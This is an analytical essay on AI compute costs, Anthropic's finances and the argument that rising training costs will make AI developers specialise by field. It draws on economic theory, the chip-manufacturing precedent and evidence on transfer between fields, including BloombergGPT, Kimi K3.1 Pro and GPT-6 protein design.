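All the elasticities below 1 depend on compute continuing to get cheaper. In the first months of 2026, however, the hourly price of renting a graphics chip rose about 30%, according to Epoch AI, which considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If a developer needed five times the compute and paid 30% more for each unit, its bill would grow 6.5-fold, faster than its compute, and the elasticity would be 1.16. Few developers face that full increase, because most of their capacity comes under longer contracts at older prices, and newer chips do more work in an hour.

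Demand explains the rise. According to Epoch AI's summary, Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though the two are hard to compare directly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in spending, which is climbing because usage grows faster than compute gets cheaper. In April, Axios expected the largest data-centre operators to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand.

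#### The premium on short-term capacity

A compute shortage can raise a developer's costs. In its third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill on short-term commitments. The company said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

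Anthropic doesn't disclose the premium, but one of about 50% over long-term capacity could explain the entire rise in the ratio. At that premium, the short-term capacity that cost $5.0 billion would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts. The total compute bill would then have been about $8.2 billion, or 48% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. The true premium could be higher or lower, because the second quarter may have included some short-term capacity too.

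Anthropic may be paying a large premium in one of its deals. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, that is $5.70 per H100-hour, above the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu consider normal for a similar chip. If the part of Colossus 2 were as powerful as Colossus 1, the price would halve to about $2.85, which is within the normal range.

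The expensive capacity helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, although Rubio-Licht attributes the loss mainly to computing costs.

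#### Long-term commitments

Developers can avoid the premium by reserving capacity years ahead. Anthropic does this through a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases dedicated equipment in data centres that partners run. Forlini reports five-year leases under the programme worth $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic expects this capacity to replace its short-term compute at lower cost.

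Anthropic gets the discount by committing to payments that stay the same if sales disappoint. Its purchase and lease commitments come to about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total. Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion in the company's seven largest arrangements is non-cancellable. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models from month to month.

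About $448 billion of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. That is 2.7 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter compute bill and 1.5 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. To keep compute between 48% and 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180–220 billion a year, around three times the present level. OpenAI's revenue has tripled in a year and Anthropic's has grown faster, so Anthropic could reach that level if growth continues for another year or two. If growth stopped now, the annual payments would exceed Anthropic's revenue. Its $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover about 17 months of payments.

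These commitments lock in less growth than they first appear to. If Anthropic's compute bill kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, it would pass $105 billion in about eight months. If the company bought only what its contracts require, it would expand far more slowly than it has been.

Falling prices make the revenue less certain. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan. The falling cost of a given level of capability also threatens the leaders' revenue, because a rival that can cheaply match a leader's older model can also undercut its price.

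#### Borrowing costs and the price of equipment

Borrowing raises costs less than a shortage does. Anthropic leases more than a gigawatt of Google's chips from a company that financed them with $34.5 billion of debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that the largest part, $24 billion, carries 5.75% interest because the chip designer Broadcom promises to cover most losses if Anthropic stops paying. Another $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5%. On a five-year loan with equal yearly payments, the higher rate raises each payment by about 8%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference.

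A shortage of one component would raise the cost of a training run in proportion to that component's share of the total. Cottier and colleagues estimate that server parts other than the AI chips, including ordinary memory, made up 29% of a run's amortised cost. If the price of those parts doubled, the run would cost 29% more, which would offset well over half of one year's improvement in chip performance per dollar.

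The largest pressure would come from the total supply of chips. Investment by the big data-centre operators has grown about 70% a year and compute per dollar has grown 1.49-fold, so the new capacity they buy each year grows 2.5-fold. If the leading developers want fourfold growth and can no longer get it by taking a larger share of the world's chips, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI projects $770 billion of such investment in 2026, so 2027 would need about $2.1 trillion, but Epoch AI projects a little over $1 trillion for that year.

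## The argument that rising costs will make developers specialise

A developer that cannot pay to lead in every field can respond in several ways, and three of them are easy to confuse.

- *Model specialisation* means training a model to be better in one field than rivals' models, at the expense of other fields.
- *Product focus* means selling a general model mainly to one kind of customer or for one kind of work.
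- *Leaving the frontier* means no longer training models that are among the most compute-intensive of their time. The company might close, merge with another, or build products on a model that someone else trained.

A company that sells AI to law firms could train a model that is excellent at legal work and mediocre at the rest, add legal search tools to its own general model, or fine-tune another developer's open-weight model on legal documents. Its customers might not notice the difference, but its training costs would differ greatly. Adding search tools is product focus, which saves almost nothing on training because the company still pays for a general model. Fine-tuning another developer's model avoids most of the cost. The prediction that rising costs will make developers specialise is about model specialisation, so a company that only focuses on business customers doesn't confirm it.

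### Ilya Sutskever's prediction

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he predicted AI companies would end up in different fields. He was talking about systems he expects in 5 to 20 years.

More pre-training makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. Sutskever thinks this has led people to imagine advanced AI as a finished system that can do every job. He expects something closer to a very bright 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Much of that learning would happen on the job, after the system's release.

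In the past, when one company made an advance, others eventually produced something similar and pushed prices down. Sutskever expects companies with these fast learners to compete too, but by specialising, as rivals do in markets and in evolution. One company would have used a great deal of compute and experience to become outstanding at litigation, and another would have done the same in a different line of work. Each would see the other's lead and choose not to learn that work from scratch.

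Patel objected that a system able to learn any job makes this division unnecessary. The company that built it first could set a copy to learn each job in the economy. He also pointed out that the copies could merge what they learned, which people cannot do. Companies would end up in different fields only if several of them built such a system at the same time and started in different places. Sutskever called the argument valid, but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently in practice.

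Patel has the stronger argument here. Sutskever's reasoning explains why a company would stay out of a field where a rival already has a long lead, but not why the first company would stop at one field. Sutskever expects several companies to build such systems at roughly the same time, which would leave some fields open to each of them. Even then, a rich enough company could enter many fields at once, because copies of its system can learn in parallel. Cost is the obvious thing that might stop it.

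### The argument from cost

A version of the argument based on cost applies to today's models as well. It has four premises:

1. The cost of leading in every field outgrows a developer's means.
2. Much of that cost is field-specific, so a developer saves a lot by dropping fields.
3. A developer can defend a lead in one field.
4. A developer that cannot lead everywhere picks a field, instead of leaving the frontier, merging or renting a model.

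Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has so far kept pace with spending on compute, which is an obvious objection to the first premise. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, written around the time of GPT-4.5, the blogger tmychow nevertheless forecast that the cost would soon strain even the largest technology companies. The forecast multiplies GPT-4's training cost of $63 million by 300 to get $19 billion for a leading model in 2028. A data centre costs roughly 8 to 16 times as much as a single run in it, so the up-front investment would be $152–304 billion. The lower figure would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow.

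That forecast looks too high, because it assumes that better chips will barely lower the price of compute. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the same compute would cost about a seventh as much after five years. The run would then cost about $2.6 billion and the data centre $21–41 billion, comparable with the $35 billion capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana.

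In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) consider it unclear whether the investment a leading model requires will grow faster than the profits developers expect from it. They also point out that no sector can outgrow the whole economy for ever, so growth in training costs must eventually slow. The argument's first premise is more convincing for smaller companies, because most independent developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic already earn too little to lead in every field.

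### Shared and field-specific cost

Even a developer that has run short of money saves little by dropping fields unless much of its spending is specific to those fields. Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for each field of application, and a low cost for each use. Pre-training is mostly a *shared cost*, meaning that it improves the model at everything, while adapting the model to one field is a *field-specific cost*.

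Suppose there are ten fields of equal value. A generalist pays the shared cost once and the field-specific cost ten times, while a one-field firm pays each of them once:

generalist's cost = shared cost + 10 × cost per field

one-field firm's cost = shared cost + cost per field

The table compares two industries in which the generalist pays the same total.

| | High shared cost | High field-specific cost |
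|---|---|---|
| Shared cost | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost per field | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Generalist, all ten fields | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| One-field firm | $6.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Saving from specialising | 41% | 82% |
| Ten one-field firms together | $65 billion | $20 billion |

If the shared cost is high, a firm that gives up nine-tenths of the market still pays 59% of what the generalist pays. To break even, it must earn $6.5 billion from its one field, while the generalist needs only $1.1 billion from each. If the field-specific cost is high instead, the one-field firm needs $2 billion, so it can make up the difference much more easily by charging higher prices.

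The effect of rising costs therefore depends on which cost rises. If the shared cost doubles to $12 billion in the industry where it is high, the generalist pays $17 billion and the one-field firm $12.5 billion, so the saving from specialising shrinks from 41% to 26%. If the cost per field doubles instead, the generalist pays $16 billion and the one-field firm $7 billion, and the saving grows to 56%.

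A rising shared cost also reduces the number of firms that can survive. Suppose customers in each field pay $3.3 billion more than it costs to serve them, or $33 billion across all ten. Three generalists with costs of $11 billion each can break even, but only one can after the shared cost doubles. A one-field firm can't survive in either case, because it would need two to four times what its whole field pays.

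For a developer on a fixed budget, the number of fields it can afford is

(budget − shared cost) ÷ cost per field

A developer with $5.5 billion, half of what a generalist spends, can train competitive models for four fields if the shared cost is $1 billion, but for none if it is $6 billion. A company whose budget falls behind a rising shared cost may therefore have to stop developing frontier models soon after it gives up its first field.

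Specialisation never lowers the industry's total bill, because every extra firm repeats the shared cost. Even in the industry where specialising is cheap, a generalist that has already paid the shared cost can enter a new field for $1 billion, while a newcomer pays $2 billion. A one-field firm's best chance of competing is to spend more on its field than the generalist does. With the generalist's $11 billion budget, it could spend ten times as much on that field in either industry, although the tenth billion would probably buy a much smaller improvement than the first.

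Real developers seem closer to the case where shared costs are high. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra considered fine-tuning far cheaper than pre-training, but a few months later *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025) argued that costs were moving from pre-training to fine-tuning. Sutskever thinks that pre-trained models resemble one another because developers train them on the same data, and that companies' models start to differ during reinforcement learning. By the time of Grok 4, reinforcement learning may have taken about half of a leading model's training compute.

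Suppose a developer spends half of an $11 billion budget on reinforcement learning, split equally among ten fields, and training in one field does not improve the model in the others. A firm serving one field would pay $5.5 billion for the shared half and $0.55 billion for its own field, or $6.05 billion in total, saving 45%. That is only slightly more than the 41% in the high-shared-cost column, even though the example assumes no transfer between fields. If training a model to write software also makes it better at law, part of the reinforcement learning budget is a shared cost, and specialising saves less.

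### Whether a developer can defend a lead in one field

A firm that specialises in one field can charge more than a generalist only while its model is better. Martens thinks specialised models can still sell at premium prices, but expects any advantage in training data to erode quickly because developers extract knowledge from one another's models through distillation. By Martens' account, DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on 800,000 worked examples, which it generated with its own DeepSeek-V3 and with Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and probably OpenAI's o1. Within weeks, another team had fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 such examples. But distillation has limits, and Martens cites research in which small models learned less well from a much more capable teacher model.

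The market on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can send requests to many models, looks divided by field, but the most used models change often. When tmychow looked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model for programming, DeepSeek-V3 for finance and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, for health. The average model stayed among the five most used for about six weeks, and the median for three. These figures overstate how quickly developers lose their lead, since a model often drops out because the same company has released a better one. They do suggest that OpenRouter's customers switch readily.

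In other industries, firms can defend a specialised lead under the right conditions. Tmychow gives the example of proprietary trading, where firms trade with their own money and a few dominate each type of asset. These firms protect their methods with strict confidentiality agreements and non-compete clauses that can last three years. Some also have infrastructure that is hard to copy, such as the microwave towers that carry prices between exchanges in Chicago and New Jersey faster than cables can. Good tower sites are scarce and the profit from being fastest is limited, so new firms look for a different advantage instead of building another network.

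This is very close to the behaviour Sutskever predicts, but AI developers lack much of the protection. California, where many of them are based, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, and researchers take ideas with them when they change companies. The markets also differ in size. A rival declines to repeat an investment when the field is too small to reward two firms, but programming is worth many billions of dollars a year, which can justify spending by several companies. Sutskever's reasoning therefore applies better to small fields than to the ones developers most want to lead.

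The specialist's best reply is that some knowledge comes only from doing the work. A company that has handled thousands of insurance claims has records of what went wrong, and a rival can't obtain all of them by querying the company's model. But the insurers may own those records. Korinek and Vipra give the example of a healthcare provider that already holds data on its patients' treatment and can use it to fine-tune a general model. In that case the customer has the data that is hard to copy, and can take it to whichever developer offers the best terms.

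### The alternatives to picking a field

A developer that has fallen behind has alternatives to rebuilding the company around a single field, and some are easier. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra connect these deals with the rising investment that leading models require. Adept is a particular problem for the fourth premise, because it specialised from the start in models that operate software and other computer tools, and still lost its independence.

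Renting is more attractive for a company that wants to serve one field. In the ten-field model, a firm that downloads an open-weight model pays little or nothing towards the shared cost. If the shared cost is $6 billion and each field costs $0.5 billion, the firm's total cost falls from $6.5 billion to not much more than $0.5 billion. Martens recommends this to European companies, which could build smaller models and applications on top of large ones without the risk of training a large model themselves. This would produce a specialised model, but its developer would have stopped training frontier models or never have trained one.

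A company that rents a model also depends on its supplier. Korinek and Vipra warn that a developer may favour its own products over those of customers who build on its model, or favour some customers over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of competitors. A company that works in only one field might therefore want its own model. It could protect itself more cheaply with an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it has been downloaded. This would work as long as the company did not lose too many customers by being several months behind the best closed models.

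The fourth premise is the weakest. It could hold for a developer that has already paid for a good general model, can no longer improve it in every field, and still has enough money to lead in one. That developer has little reason to throw the model away. But it has to pay the shared cost again for each new generation, so it may stay in its chosen field for only one or two.

### Escalation, proliferation and price competition

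John Sutton of the London School of Economics explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a few firms continue to dominate some markets however large those markets grow. If a firm only has to pay a fixed price to enter, such as the cost of one efficient factory, a larger market has room for more firms. But if firms can win customers by spending more on advertising or research, the leaders spend more as the market grows. Newcomers have to match that spending, so the number of firms need not rise. Sutton tested this on 20 food and drink industries in six countries.

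Training compute fits the second pattern, because developers choose how much to spend and raise the amount to attract customers. Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) extended the theory to industries in which research can go in several directions. Firms can outspend rivals on the same line of technology (*escalate*) or develop separate lines for separate groups of customers (*proliferate*).

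A simplified version of the theory shows why this matters. Let *Y* be the market's total sales and *R* the research spending of the firm that spends most. Suppose that a firm spending *K* times as much would earn a fraction *a* of total sales, after the costs of production. The market is stable only if that move doesn't pay:

*a* × *Y* ≤ *K* × *R*, and so *R* ÷ *Y* ≥ *a* ÷ *K*

The top spender has to recover *R* from its own sales, so its share of the market must be at least *a* ÷ *K*. The size of the market does not affect this minimum.

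If a firm could win 40% of total sales by spending twice the highest existing research budget, the top spender must have at least 20% of the market, so there is room for at most five equal firms. If the market is instead split into ten equal fields, and research for one is useless in the others, doubling the highest budget in a field wins 40% of that field's sales, or 4% of the whole market. The top spender in a field then needs at least 20% of that field, or 2% of the whole market, so there is room for up to 50 equal firms. Sutton's example of proliferation is the flowmeter, an instrument that measures the flow of a liquid or gas. Different uses require different physical principles, and a few firms did not take over the industry even though it spent heavily on research.

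Which pattern AI follows depends on whether a better general model wins customers in every field. Tmychow thinks better general models have done so until now, because gains have come mainly from more compute and have not stayed within niches. On that evidence, developers are escalating, and Sutton's theory predicts a few large generalists. Tmychow expects developers to settle into niches only if scaling becomes less effective, for instance because reinforcement learning fails to carry over between fields. Each company would then concentrate on the kind of research it does best. Specialisation would result from a lower return on general spending, and could happen even if training costs stopped rising.

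Price competition gives developers a separate reason to make their products different. If customers consider two firms' products interchangeable, each firm can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit and neither firm recovers what it spent on research. Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to this point in November 2024. OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only 55% of the time on a public ranking in which users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, and many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months.

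Higher training costs make such competition more damaging, because a developer has more to recover. But a developer can escape it without specialising its model. Avner Shaked and Sutton showed in 1982 that two firms can both make a profit if one offers better quality at a higher price, and sellers of cheap open-weight models already compete with the leaders in this way. Martens lists other options, such as selling higher-value services or bundling a model with something customers already buy, as Microsoft does with its office software. Most of these are forms of product focus. The pressure may also have eased since 2024, because Anthropic's entire compute bill was only about half of its revenue in mid-2026.

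Korinek and Vipra themselves expect market concentration to be a greater risk than developers dividing into separate fields. A developer gains economies of scale from pre-training because it can spread a large fixed cost over many customers, and economies of scope because it can use one model in many industries. A rising fixed cost therefore pushes the industry towards a *natural monopoly*, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two. A leader might also pull further ahead by using its own models to develop better ones.

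The market has so far grown strongly, which works against this. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 models from 16 developers had beaten the original version. xAI reached the top three only 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that a newcomer willing to spend enough could still enter the market. All of these developers competed with general models, so there was little specialisation during either GPT-4's early monopoly or the competition that followed.

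### What happened in chip manufacturing

Chip manufacturing is the closest precedent, because the cost of staying at its frontier has risen for more than half a century. An advanced factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and now costs $10–20 billion or more, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* puts a factory for the newest generation of chips, called 2 nm, at over $30 billion.

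Most chipmakers dropped out of the frontier as the cost rose. Semiconductor Engineering's *Regaining The Edge In U.S. Chip Manufacturing* reports that 18 chipmakers could produce the leading generation, 130 nm, in 2001. Tmychow puts the number at 26 in the early 2000s. Yole Group counts only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as still competing at the frontier in 2026. All three are working on 2 nm, and they have not divided the frontier by field.

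GlobalFoundries, then one of the largest contract chip manufacturers, stopped competing to make the most advanced chips in August 2018. It had planned to begin limited production of 7 nm chips that year and was already installing the expensive machines, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. GlobalFoundries (2018) announced that it was putting the 7 nm programme on hold indefinitely, cutting staff and moving its engineers to "differentiated" chips, such as those for radio communication and low-power devices. It explained that fewer of its customers were designing chips for the most advanced processes.

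The market it turned to was large and required much less investment. GlobalFoundries' *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2021) cites an estimate that chips outside the leading edge accounted for 73% of contract manufacturers' revenue in 2020 but only 33% of their capital spending. Leading-edge chips therefore required about 5.5 times as much capital spending per dollar of revenue.

It is less clear how well the company defended its new position. Chips that customers could not have made elsewhere without a significant redesign rose from 47% of its output in 2018 to 61% in 2020, by its own estimate. But a manufacturer with unique products should be able to charge more for them, and SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries $GFS IPO* found that its price per wafer, the disc of silicon on which chips are made, was falling. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* compares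 2019 with 2014:

| Manufacturer | Change in revenue per wafer, 2014–2019 |
|---|---|
| TSMC | +13% |
| GlobalFoundries | −2% |
| UMC | −14% |
| SMIC | −19% |

GlobalFoundries did best of the three manufacturers without a 7 nm process, but only TSMC, which had one, earned more per wafer than before. The comparison covers little more than a year of the new strategy, so it is better evidence about the value of being at the frontier than about the success of specialising.

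The industry's larger response to rising costs was to separate design from manufacturing. ICLE describes how companies such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom paid a manufacturer for each wafer instead of needing their own factories. Nvidia could then specialise in graphics chips, Qualcomm in wireless chips and Broadcom in networking chips, while a few manufacturers spread the cost of their factories over many customers. Contract manufacturers' share of chip production rose from about 9% in 2000 to more than 33% in 2020, according to GlobalFoundries' filing. The ten-field model gives the same result when firms can rent what the shared cost pays for. A few companies bear that cost, and many others rent from them and specialise.

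GlobalFoundries specialised by leaving the frontier, combining two outcomes that the argument from cost treats as alternatives. An AI developer would find that harder to do. Older chip processes stay valuable for years, and ICLE cites estimates that TSMC's most profitable process in 2024 was 7 nm, two generations behind its newest. But the cost of matching a given AI model falls perhaps 4.5-fold a year, so a developer that stops investing will soon have little that others can't make cheaply. GlobalFoundries also moved into products whose quality depends more on circuit design and special materials than on the smallest transistors, so the leaders' main advantage mattered less. A specialised AI developer has no such protection if a larger general model also improves in the developer's field.

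## Whether a general model can match a specialised one

General models now match or beat specialised ones in many fields where the work is text or code. They do much worse at loading a dishwasher with a robot's hands or predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. How much a developer saves by dropping fields from training depends mostly on *transfer*, the improvement in one field that comes from training in another.

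### How transfer changes the cost of generality

Transfer happens because many fields use the same skills. A model that learns from programming to break a problem into steps and check each one can do the same with a tax question. Suppose that a dollar spent on training in one field helps every other field as much as *t* dollars spent there directly. A generalist that spends *s* on each of ten fields then has, in every field,

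effective training = *s* × (1 + 9*t*)

A one-field firm has to spend that whole amount on its own field to keep up. The table applies this to the earlier example of a developer with an $11 billion budget, half of it shared and half split equally among ten fields.

| *t* | One-field firm's spending on its field | Total with the shared half | Saving from specialising |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | $0.30 billion | $5.80 billion | 47% |
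| 0 | $0.55 billion | $6.05 billion | 45% |
| 0.2 | $1.54 billion | $7.04 billion | 36% |
| 0.6 | $3.52 billion | $9.02 billion | 18% |
| 1 | $5.50 billion | $11.00 billion | 0% |

Even with weak transfer (*t* = 0.2), the specialist has to use almost three times as much compute on its field as it would without transfer. A negative *t* means interference, where training in one field makes the model worse at others.

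Several things could keep transfer between fields low. A model has a finite number of parameters, so storing more knowledge of one field leaves less room for others. Mixture-of-experts models loosen this limit by adding parameters with little extra computation per token. Training on one field can also interfere with what the model learned about another, because both adjust many of the same parameters. Private data limits transfer too, since a model cannot learn from public text what a company has kept in its own records.

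The last obstacle is that reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers. A computer can check a program by running it, but it can't easily tell whether a legal strategy was wise. In fields like law, a developer has to pay experts to score answers or rely on skills carrying over from fields where answers can be checked.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The financial-data company Bloomberg was early to train a specialised model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) argued that general models could not replace models built for one field. But Bloomberg also had many tasks that suited a general model, so it trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, which means almost half the data came from outside finance.

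The model has 50.6 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it for about 53 days on 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and stopped after 569 billion tokens because its predictions on held-out text were no longer improving. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that the run took 0.65 million chip-hours and cost $2.67 million. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a training compute of 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of GPT-3's.

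The financial data helped BloombergGPT do better on financial tasks overall than three open general models of similar scale, including BLOOM, which was trained with more than twice as much compute.

OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared it with BloombergGPT on public financial tests, giving GPT-4 no special training and at most a few examples in the prompt. The table also includes much smaller models that researchers had trained for each task. Scores are out of 100.

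| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging opinions in posts and headlines | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold prices | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 69 |

GPT-4 scored lower than BloombergGPT only at finding names in text. Financial training may not explain even that, because GPT-NeoX, a general model trained with a third of the compute, matched BloombergGPT's score of 61 on this task in Wu and colleagues' tests.

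GPT-4 had probably used more than a hundred times as much compute as BloombergGPT, and it may have seen some of the public test material in training. The comparison therefore shows that a much larger general model can make up for having less financial data, not that such data is useless. OpenAI could also spread the cost of its model over customers in every industry.

Bloomberg could not easily have closed the gap by training a larger model. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model trained on Bloomberg's budget needed at least 1.1 trillion tokens, and the company had about 700 billion. Wu and colleagues could have added general text, but they had little more financial text to add and did not want its share to fall below half. Other specialists would face the same shortage as compute grows. Under the square-root rule, ten times the compute requires about three times the text, and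 a single field may not have that much.

### What reinforcement learning in one field does for others

Reinforcement learning can use problems written for training, so it depends less on the supply of existing text. The evidence is mixed on whether its gains transfer to other kinds of tasks.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were strong at mathematics. The tests covered other kinds of reasoning, such as programming, science questions and planning, as well as conversation and following instructions. The gains in mathematics carried over to other fields in some models but not in others.

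The training method explained much of the difference. In a controlled experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a version that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while a version that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general ability. Reinforcement learning changes a model's existing behaviour less because the model learns from answers it wrote itself.

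How much a model benefits from training in other fields also depends on the field. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and table reading. Training in other fields clearly improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, while performance in logic, simulation and table reading improved mostly when the model trained on them directly. Training on an even mixture of all six caused little apparent interference, which counts against the idea that a general model must give up skill in one field to gain it in another.

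The paper's explanation is that the model had already learned a lot about mathematics, programming and science in pre-training, and reinforcement learning brought this knowledge out. Some of what looks like transfer between fields would then be a delayed benefit of pre-training, whose compute is shared across fields. Within mathematics and programming, scores improved most readily on the easier tests. This weakens the case that developers at the frontier can make a model general with little extra compute, because they compete on hard problems.

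The question is still open. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says the extent of transfer is actively debated, but argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled. To compare model families and training methods, it trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. It also trained a second version of the Qwen model on 5,000 programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps. Experiments this small are only indirect evidence about frontier models, which train for much longer on many more kinds of task.

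Besides relying on transfer, developers build or buy training environments, each of which combines a set of tasks, the software needed to do them and a way to score the result. An accounting environment needs different software and scoring from one for legal research, so each field adds its own cost. Developers would not need environments for other fields if training in mathematics taught a model everything. But a developer can reuse an environment for later models, and a supplier can sell the same one to several developers, so a lead based on it is hard to keep.

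Developers can also combine field-specific training into one general model. According to Hugging Face's notes on Kimi K3, Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train nine expert versions, which differed in field and in how much reasoning they did. It then trained a single model on guidance from all nine. Training the experts separately keeps the fields from interfering with one another at that stage, while still giving Moonshot a single model to sell.

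### Removing one field from training

Kimi K3.1 Pro allows a more direct measurement of transfer at large scale because Moonshot deliberately left a field out of its training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement-learning environments but kept general programming. Moonshot then tested how well this model and a similar version that had kept the material could find and exploit flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

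| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

The released model kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points) without training aimed at hacking. Most of that gain probably came from general progress in programming and in carrying out long tasks.

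Removing the material still doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved it from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it. A developer that only wants to be competent in a field can get most of the performance through transfer, but one that wants to lead may have to train in the field itself.

Transfer is probably weaker in general than this result suggests. Hacking is close to ordinary programming, which also involves finding flaws in code, so transfer might help a model much less in medicine or law. Kimi K3.1 Pro also builds on Kimi K3, which may have learned about cyberattacks before Moonshot removed anything.

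Strong general scores don't guarantee strength in every field. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on popular tests, but its hacking ability was far behind theirs in an independent British test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It also lagged in mathematics.

### Protein design

Protein design is a harder test of transfer because the model has to design a three-dimensional molecule. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can bind to. Researchers have mostly designed new proteins with specialised models, such as RFdiffusion from the University of Washington.

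In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins through reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes how one model designed a protein to interact with a receptor called IL-7Rα. The model first proposed how the two might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

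The protein company Onava made 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19%. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because success varies widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes against one of the five targets and a single success against another.

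GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The 10.9% success rate is therefore for the general and specialised models combined.

In a second laboratory experiment, the models generated new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound to the target. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) could still bind. Redesigning part of a known structure is easier than inventing a new protein, so these higher rates don't mean that the models had overtaken the specialists.

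On some computer tests, OpenAI's models did beat specialised ones:

| Test | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

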